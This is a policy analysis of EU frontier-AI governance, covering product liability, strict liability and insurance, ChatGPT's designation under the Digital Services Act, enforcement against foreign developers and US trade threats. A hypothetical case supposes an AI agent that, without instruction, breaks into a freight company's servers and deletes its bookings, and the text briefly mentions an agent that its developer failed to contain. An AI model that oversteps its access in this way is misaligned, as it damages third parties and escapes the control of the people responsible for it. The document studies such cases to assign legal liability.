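The EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In October, Virkkunen told European Newsroom, a group of news agencies, that she was sure the countries now unwilling to regulate would return to the question fairly soon. The UN effort is at an early stage. At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

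The United States has been the main obstacle in public. In September, it rejected any push to regulate AI at the UN, just as the 20 countries issued their call (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). Its own framework for testing models, which President Trump ordered in 2026, is voluntary. By Amodei's account, the White House had softened its position somewhat by November, when it backed embedded evaluators in an accord with the industry. That still falls short of accepting an international body with a say over American companies.

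Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global governance with them, though she expects it to take time. Congress could pass stricter domestic rules, but Trump could veto them, and Congress cannot negotiate a treaty without the president. The election therefore improves the prospects for American legislation more than those for a global agreement before 2029.

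China is more open to talks, at least in general terms. In 2025 it proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation, headquartered in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping met Carney on 17 November 2026, and according to the Canadian account they agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the account names no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026)). Beijing and Washington have both rejected calls to slow development because each fears losing ground to the other.

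Sharing incident reports and using compatible tests would require much less from either government than limiting development would, and the countries that signed in September could begin there. The AI Office would learn sooner about an incident in Canada or Singapore, and could reuse tests that others had already checked. The United States or China could later join a system that was already working.

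## Can liability law and platform law fill the gaps?

Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so no official has to predict the danger first. Mark Zuckerberg relied on this idea when he opposed the September call to slow down. In the EU, liability puts uneven pressure on developers. New rules make it easier for people to sue the makers of defective software, but if an AI agent damages a business's systems, the business must rely on national law. The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of ChatGPT, but it does little to regulate how companies train their models.

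### How liability could change a developer's choices

A developer usually knows better than a regulator what could go wrong with its model and what prevention would cost. If the developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, it gains from any safeguard that costs less than the harm prevented. Suppose a €5 million safeguard would cut the chance of a €1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by €10 million, so the developer should buy the safeguard, even if no regulator has foreseen the accident.

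The company may decide differently if it expects to pay only part of the bill:

- If it has only €300 million, it cannot pay more than that. The safeguard then saves it €3 million in expected payments, which is less than the safeguard costs.
- If victims could prove that the model caused the harm in only four cases out of ten, the expected saving would be €4 million, again too little.
- If the €1 billion loss falls on 50 million people, each loses €20, and hardly anyone sues over €20. Consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people at once, but someone still has to organise and fund the case.

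Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what it could pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The problem is worst for the disasters that most concern people who worry about frontier AI, such as a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use through the cloud. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which is highly relevant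 to AI agents.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model already on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra, stays under the 1985 law unless its developer substantially modifies it. An update that changes what the model does in an unforeseen way and makes it more dangerous, for example, would count as a substantial modification.

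Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has compensated someone can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. It also excludes purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination. Member states cannot cap the compensation.

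EU product liability law does not treat information as a product, which could make it harder to win claims over a chatbot's answers. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information too. The injured person would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice.

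The EU also made these cases easier to prove. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product is defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product is likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

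A Commission finding that a developer had broken Article 55 of the AI Act might therefore help injured people in court. The developer would answer that Article 55 deals with large-scale risk and is not a product safety rule for individuals, and it is hard to predict which side would win.

The most important defence for frontier developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. Since tests for hidden or deceptive behaviour are still weak, this defence could succeed in the cases that matter most. Member states can remove it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it, so a government that wanted stricter liability for frontier AI could start by doing that without waiting for a new EU law.

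### When the model is inside someone else's product

If a medication reminder app built on a frontier developer's model tells a patient to take a double dose, the patient can sue the firm that sells the app. If the model was defective and made the app defective, the patient can also sue the developer as the maker of a component, and can claim the full amount from either company. The definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services, so it seems to cover a model that the app accesses over the internet.

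The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or the firm's instructions. Developers will often argue this, because the firm wrote the prompts and chose the tools.

If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The representative that foreign developers must appoint under the AI Act appears to meet the directive's definition, so the role would carry more financial risk than one might expect from its administrative duties.

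Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds such a model into its product is then liable for the model's defects instead of the developer. Companies that give away model weights may still be acting commercially, especially if they do it to win customers for other services, but unlike sellers of closed models, they can argue that they are exempt.

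### Why the second liability law failed

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes EU governments' diplomats as indifferent to the proposed AI Liability Directive, and notes doubts about whether the EU needed a second law when it was already extending product liability to software. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025. It cited "no foreseeable agreement", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*.

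Members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to save the AI liability directive. Axel Voss, who was steering the bill, and Brando Benifei asked the Commission to include an updated version in its digital simplification package (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*). But in May, Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The simplification package, which included the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not revive it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, and Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against suing over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action against European Commission*).

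Voss complained that the decision left AI liability to a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems", while the computer scientist Peter van der Putten suggested that its effect might be modest because of newer laws such as the AI Act (both quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). Van der Putten's argument is more convincing for consumers than for businesses, because the Product Liability Directive gives consumers similar help with proof. Fines under the AI Act do not go to victims. A study for Parliament by the law professor Andrea Bertolini found even the new product liability rules inadequate for AI and urged the Commission to strengthen its proposal instead of dropping it (CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*).

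### An agent wrecks a freight company's systems

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to compare delivery prices. A software firm built the agent on a frontier developer's model. Without anyone telling it to, the agent breaks into a freight company's servers and deletes the bookings. The company spends €200,000 restoring them and loses €1.8 million in orders.

| Loss | Product Liability Directive | National law on fault |
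|---|---|---|
| Restoring the bookings, €200,000 | No claim | Possible if someone was careless |
| Lost orders, €1.8 million | No claim | Possible in France; uncertain in Germany |
| Private files on an employee's own laptop | Yes, if the agent or model was defective | Possible if someone was careless |
| Injury to a patient whose medicine did not arrive | Possible, but hard to link to the defect | Possible, with the same difficulty |

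The freight company's product liability claim fails because the company is not a natural person and used the data for work. The EU has no rules on fault, so such claims generally fall under national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The freight company could sue the retailer for giving the agent too much access, but the retailer may have used an ordinary product exactly as intended. The freight company has a better claim against the software firm if the firm gave the agent powerful tools without limiting or monitoring them. The frontier developer probably has the most money, but the case against it is the hardest to prove. The freight company would have to show that the developer released the model without reasonable safeguards, and the best evidence is in confidential test results and the Model Report. If the developer had followed the Code, a court might well accept that it had been careful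 enough.

The result also depends on the country. French law in principle makes a careless company pay for any kind of loss it causes, while German law mainly protects specific interests, such as property, against carelessness. German courts have treated the deletion of data from a company's own disks as property damage, in which case the company that lost the data can also recover for the lost orders. If the bookings were on rented cloud servers, it might recover much less.

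The withdrawn directive would have helped only partly, because its power to order disclosure was limited to high-risk systems, and a tool that compares delivery prices is not high-risk.

A victim has a simpler case when the developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in July 2026, because the same company built the model, gave it the task and failed to contain it. Product liability would still not help a business. It might not help an individual either, because a developer can defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there.

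### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the freight company would have to prove only that the agent caused the loss, not carelessness or a defect. In 2020, Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In the freight case, the operator would probably be the retailer, which can do little to make the model safer, so for frontier AI it makes more sense to hold the developer liable.

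Critics can fairly object that a developer should not pay for every crime someone commits with its model. Such liability might lead developers to withhold useful features, and small developers would find the risk harder to bear than large ones. A narrower rule would meet much of this objection by making developers strictly liable, to businesses as well as individuals, only when a model breaks into outside systems without anyone instructing it to. A member state could probably adopt such a rule alone, because the Product Liability Directive bars stricter national rules on defective products but leaves room for claims on other grounds. An EU law would avoid adding to the differences between national rules.

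Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, but compulsory insurance could reduce it. Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, operators are liable without fault and must generally carry at least €700 million in cover. Governments add public money above that amount.

If the developer with €300 million had to insure against the full €1 billion, it would have a reason to buy the €5 million safeguard, provided its insurer cut the premium by more than the safeguard's price. The insurer would also have a financial reason to check the developer's safety claims.

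But insurers have few past losses on which to base premiums, and they would depend on the same imperfect tests as the AI Office. If they could not tell a safe developer from a reckless one, they would charge both the same premium, and insurance could make the reckless one less careful. A single flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day, which insurers find much harder to cover than scattered accidents. Insurance would work best for serious but limited harm, such as the attack on the freight company. Victims or taxpayers would pay for any losses above the insured amount.

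### ChatGPT as a search engine

Regulators can use platform law before anyone is hurt. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). That part covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function alone had about 159.1 million.

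OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks of its service, undergo an independent audit every year, give vetted researchers access to data and publish a register of advertisements. The audits add substantively to the AI Act's duties, but Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* that companies choose their own auditors.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" without appearing to separate its functions (2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The legal scholar Tobias Mast considers the designation defensible but expects its effect to depend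 on how the Commission applies it (2026, *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*). Other companies that build on OpenAI's models do not inherit the designation, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*.

### Why platform law cannot govern how models are built

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. *AI Act and DSA* contrasts these risks, which come from how a service operates, with those in the AI Act, which come from a model's capabilities. The DSA is well suited to a chatbot that misleads voters, but not to an agent that breaks into a freight company. The DSA's right to compensation would not help the company, because only users of the service have that right.

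The Grok investigation shows the same limit. In January, the Commission opened a case against X, the platform, over sexually explicit images under the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security). That law requires a large platform to assess the risks of a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact, so the Commission can ask what X did before it added Grok. But the Commission's power to act against a platform that integrates an AI system does not necessarily extend to the system itself (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

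Vermeulen and Lemoine see more potential in the law. They argue that a risk assessment can look "under the hood", from training data to the ranking of sources, because these affect what users see. The Commission could ask about training for that purpose, and a company might have to retrain its model to fix a problem with its service. But the duties apply only to services with users in the EU, so they give the Commission no basis to require a developer to protect its weights, contain a model during training or test whether it could help with biological weapons before any service uses it.

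The Digital Services Act could even make some lawsuits harder. It protects online services from liability for illegal content that their users post, if they remove it once they know about it. The Next Web notes that someone will have to decide whether a company is responsible for a sentence its model wrote. OpenAI would have a weak claim to the Act's protection for such a sentence, because the user supplied only the prompt.

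## Can the EU hold foreign developers to stricter rules, and at what cost?

The EU can set strict conditions for selling a frontier model in Europe, because most large developers would lose more by leaving than by complying. It has much less leverage over companies that earn little there, and over models that anyone can download. Stricter rules would probably have a modest direct cost for a big developer, but American retaliation could cost Europe much more.

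### What the European market is worth to a developer

The Act applies to a foreign company because it sells in the EU, so the company can escape the rules only by giving up those sales. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that twelve developers have probably trained a model above the Act's compute threshold. Seven of them are American and one is European. American chatbots also receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, uses these figures to argue that the Act burdens American companies unfairly. The figures also show that American companies have the most to lose by leaving the EU market.

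A rough calculation suggests how much stricter rules could cost before a company would think about leaving. Take a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, a quarter of it from the EU. Suppose new rules required:

- 50 more staff for testing and compliance, at €250,000 each a year;
- an outside audit for €1 million and a supervision fee of €5 million;
- a five-week wait before each release in the EU, which costs the company a tenth of its European sales during the wait.

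The first two items come to €18.5 million a year. Waiting costs about €24 million per major release, so three releases a year bring the total to about €90 million, or less than 4% of European sales. On these figures, the company would gain by leaving only if it kept less than four cents of each euro of those sales after paying to serve its customers. The assumptions are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion.

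The EU's position is weaker if a rule affects what the company does outside Europe. If the five-week wait applied to research instead of European sales, new products would be late everywhere. By the same method, each wait would cost the company €96 million, and it might also lose its lead to a rival that does not sell in Europe. The EU could still make such a rule a condition of sale, but developers would have a much stronger reason to fight it or leave the European market.

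### When companies kept products out of Europe

Companies have delayed several AI products in the EU, mostly because of its privacy and competition laws.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Arrived about two months after its wide release elsewhere | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2024 | Arrived about nine months after Meta put the European launch on hold | The same regulator's concerns about training on users' posts |
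| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Reached iPhones about five months after the US | The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images, 2024 | The licence gave people and companies in the EU no right to use them directly | "Unpredictable" European regulation |

Google, Apple and Meta changed or explained their consumer products and then launched them in the EU. This supports the view that companies want the European market enough to adapt, as does Sam Altman's reversal in May 2023. He suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

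Llama is the exception. Meta gave the models away, so it lost little direct income by excluding Europeans, and it put similar terms in the Llama 4 licence. The EU therefore has the least leverage over companies that do not charge for their models.

Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while companies check that they comply. That delay might be acceptable in exchange for safer models, but European businesses would bear part of the burden. A five-week wait matters most to a company whose American competitor already has the new model, or to a hospital that wants to use the model to find its security flaws before attackers do.

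The US government can also keep a model out of Europe. Bertuzzi mentions that US export controls, prompted by worries about hacking, led to the withdrawal of an Anthropic model based on Mythos. The Commission can set conditions for a model's sale, but it cannot make a company offer the model.

### Downloadable models and Chinese developers

The Commission can order a company to stop offering a downloadable model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. A European firm that has the weights can keep using them, and someone outside the EU can upload them again. Intervening is therefore most useful before release.

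Chinese companies publish many of the strongest downloadable models. Virkkunen has confirmed that the Commission sent formal questions to several Chinese firms, but has not said which firms. Neither the questions nor any replies had become public by early December. The Commission's willingness to follow up will show whether it can enforce the rules against companies with few European customers.

Chinese chatbots have only 0.03% of the European market, and 2% of German companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek, according to Nagrath. A Chinese developer that lost access to the EU market would lose very little. But traffic figures miss people who download a model and run it themselves. Regulators also worry that companies use Chinese AI unknowingly, because it can be inside other open-source software (Hodge, 2026, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*). The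 House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American businesses already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. European regulators probably have the same problem.

Fining a company with no business in Europe can achieve very little. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. The French regulator added another €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying its original order. A Chinese developer with no European office could ignore the Commission in the same way.

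The Commission would have more success with companies that could lose business in Europe, such as cloud companies that host downloadable models for customers, app stores that distribute chatbots, and European firms that build the models into products. In June 2025, Berlin's privacy regulator reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content after DeepSeek refused to remove it from German app stores itself. A similar approach could limit the commercial use of a dangerous model, though a criminal could still download it.

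Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. This stops developers from using a licence to avoid the Act, but it could leave a small European firm responsible for the safety of a frontier model it did not train. Most such firms would be wise to choose another model.

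Public buyers could put more pressure on developers without the Commission needing new powers. A ministry or hospital could require suppliers to name the models in their products and show that each model's developer complies with the Act. This would give the developer of a published model a commercial reason to answer the AI Office, though it would not make the model itself safer.

### What Washington has threatened

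The US government has repeatedly threatened trade measures over European digital rules:

- In December 2025, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies including SAP, DHL and Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.
- In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).
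- By 21 July, American lawmakers had urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported.
- On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The trade representative said this created uncertainty for the EU's trade deal with the US, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).
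- On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff. He also said the EU's penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed", as Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, reported.

None of these threats was about the AI Act, which had not yet led to any fines. But the Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the Act as another attack on American commercial interests. That risk will grow if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

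The administration also wants other countries to avoid the European model. It rejected UN regulation of AI in September. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, it drew a sharp contrast between the American and European approaches, according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. Elon Musk complained there that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal". Virkkunen replied that the difference was less "black and white", because American courts and state laws often end up addressing the same concerns.

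The November midterm elections changed the politics of AI in Congress more than they changed trade policy. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump will still decide whether to impose tariffs. To take that power away, Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

Three weeks after the election, the US trade representative's office found that the manufacturing practices of 14 economies burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on China*, 2026). The finding concerned excess factory capacity, not digital rules, so the EU could weaken the AI Act and still face the tariff. This makes a concession on AI less attractive.

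Retaliation could still be the largest cost of strict enforcement. EU companies exported about €530 billion of goods to the US in 2024. If trade stayed at that level, each extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5 billion a year in duties. American importers would pay them first, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices. By comparison, if each of the twelve developers had costs like those in the earlier example, they would pay about €1.1 billion a year in total.

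The US Supreme Court has made sudden retaliation harder by striking down Trump's largest tariffs. The administration has since relied on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation, normally of up to a year, before the US can act, so the EU would have some time to negotiate or prepare its response. Under a 2023 regulation, the EU can answer economic coercion with its own restrictions, including on services, but a trade war over one AI model would hurt both sides.

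### How far American law already goes

Stricter EU rules would be easier to defend in Washington where American law already has similar requirements. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from January 2027. In Congress, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a federal testing programme. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a second bill on 24 September 2026 to set up a permanent AI Safety Board.

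| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Federal bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AI Office | State emergency office and attorney general | New office in the financial regulator, and attorney general | Energy Department (Risk Evaluation Act); board in the Commerce Department (Schatz-Warner) |
| Internal models | Disputed | Covered | Covered | No enforcement before release (Risk Evaluation Act) |
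| Outside testing | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | By the government (Risk Evaluation Act) |
| Keeping a model off the market | Commission can order it | Supervisor cannot order it | Supervisor cannot order it | No release for developers that refuse to take part (Risk Evaluation Act) |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | At least $1 million a day (Risk Evaluation Act); up to $250,000 per violation per day (Schatz-Warner) |

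No other jurisdiction yet allows fines as large as the EU's. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, more than 300 times California's maximum. The daily penalties in the US federal bills could close much of that gap. Under the Schatz-Warner bill, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $91 million.

If the EU clearly extended the Act to internal models, it would be catching up with California and New York. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, so they have an American precedent too. The White House would find it awkward to call either measure an attack on American companies while American states impose it.

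A compulsory wait before release has a partial precedent in the Trump administration's voluntary testing framework, which may give officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days beforehand, according to Axios. OpenAI let the government review Astra this way. An EU waiting period of 25 working days would last about as long, and a company could complete both reviews at the same time. But The Next Web notes that the two governments have their own thresholds and timelines, so without coordination a company might have to prepare twice.

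The EU would be largely alone if it required approval of training runs, gave resident inspectors in companies the power to stop work, or set a legal limit on acceptable risk. Neither state law goes that far, so these measures carry the greatest risk of retaliation.

### The case that regulation makes Europe poorer

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential version of this case in a 2024 report on European competitiveness for the Commission. He argued that overlapping digital rules hold back European technology companies, especially small ones, which cannot spread the cost of compliance over many customers. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Bertuzzi summarises the industry's complaint as having to hire lawyers instead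 of engineers.

Draghi's proposal was narrower than the companies' request. In September 2025 he asked for a pause in the high-risk rules and said that the first rules had taken effect without major complications. Raposo's criticism is also about the high-risk rules, which apply to many companies that make or use products such as hiring software, and which the Omnibus has already postponed. Neither argument is very relevant to duties that apply to a dozen developers.

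The best-known cost estimates also do not cover the Act's rules for frontier models, because the original proposal they assessed contained none. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, estimated that the proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank whose figures the center used, replied that the estimate applied a worst-case cost far too widely.

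Nagrath makes a stronger point about fines, since the Act bases the maximum on a company's total revenue. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. She cites the Act's 7% maximum, which is for banned practices, but even the 3% maximum for models would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of a year's AI revenue. A company with the same AI revenue and no other business would face a much smaller maximum fine for the same breach. However, the Commission can take this into account when setting a fine, and a maximum based on AI sales alone would hardly deter a company as large as Microsoft.

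She also argues that the Act helps China because Chinese developers avoid similar costs and can spend the money on research. That would matter if compliance took up a large part of a developer's budget, but €18.5 million a year is less than many companies spend on one large training run. Slower releases would be a more serious handicap, but a waiting period that applied only in Europe would not slow American companies' releases in Asia or Africa.

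The competitiveness case also tends to leave out the European companies that buy frontier models. If 1,000 of them each spent €20,000 checking whether the same model is safe to build on, they would spend €20 million in total, more than the developer in the earlier example would spend on extra staff, audits and fees. Reliable information from the developer could save much of that. Firm enforcement of the Act would give buyers better grounds to trust a model sold in Europe, though the Act does not guarantee that the model is safe.

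Europe's own developers may have more reason to worry about the cost of complying. Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so the same staff and audit costs would take a larger share of its income. Supervision fees could rise with turnover, and the AI Office could give smaller developers more help. A lower safety standard for them would be harder to justify, because a dangerous model does the same damage whoever made it.

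### Would easier rules travel further?

Christoph argues that the EU influences other countries more through rules that are cheap to follow and useful elsewhere than through prohibitions. A company would gain by writing its Model Report to the European standard if the same report satisfied regulators in Brussels, Tokyo and Canberra, but the European report would only add expense if each regulator wanted a different one. The common format he proposed for test results would be a first step toward a shared report.

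Some evidence suggests that companies follow European rules voluntarily. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it, according to Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026). But a company can cite a law without changing how it tests a model. Christoph expects his approach to work best in countries that import AI, since countries with their own AI industries may prefer national systems. The clearest examples are the US and China, where most of the risk arises.

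The EU could make compliance easier without weakening the safeguards it requires. For example, it could accept the same incident form as California, recognise tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and stop asking for information it already has. The savings might make developers more willing to accept stricter requirements for the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

### What the EU can do alone

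The EU does not need US cooperation to evaluate models, hire more staff, revise the Code or update the compute threshold. Parliament and the Council could also require independent audits and a waiting period as conditions of sale. The US might retaliate, but it could not stop the EU from applying those conditions in its own market. Both measures resemble something that already exists in the US, which makes them the best candidates for new legislation.

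Rules on internal models would be harder to enforce. Even if the EU made reporting on them a condition of sale, officials would struggle to discover a model that a company hid in an American data centre. California and New York already collect summaries of companies' internal risks, so an agreement to share information with those states could help even if the federal government did not take part.

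In practice, the EU could not keep resident inspectors in California or check the chips in American data centres unless the US government at least tolerated it. A limit on the pace of research would also need cooperation from the US and, before long, China, because otherwise a developer that left the European market could ignore it.

Downloadable Chinese models may be the most promising subject for cooperation with the US. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that these models can have security flaws that ordinary evaluations may miss, and it recommends finding out where they are used and working with allies. The AI Office could offer to share test results on them. That would help both sides and weaken the complaint that the EU enforces its rules only against American companies.
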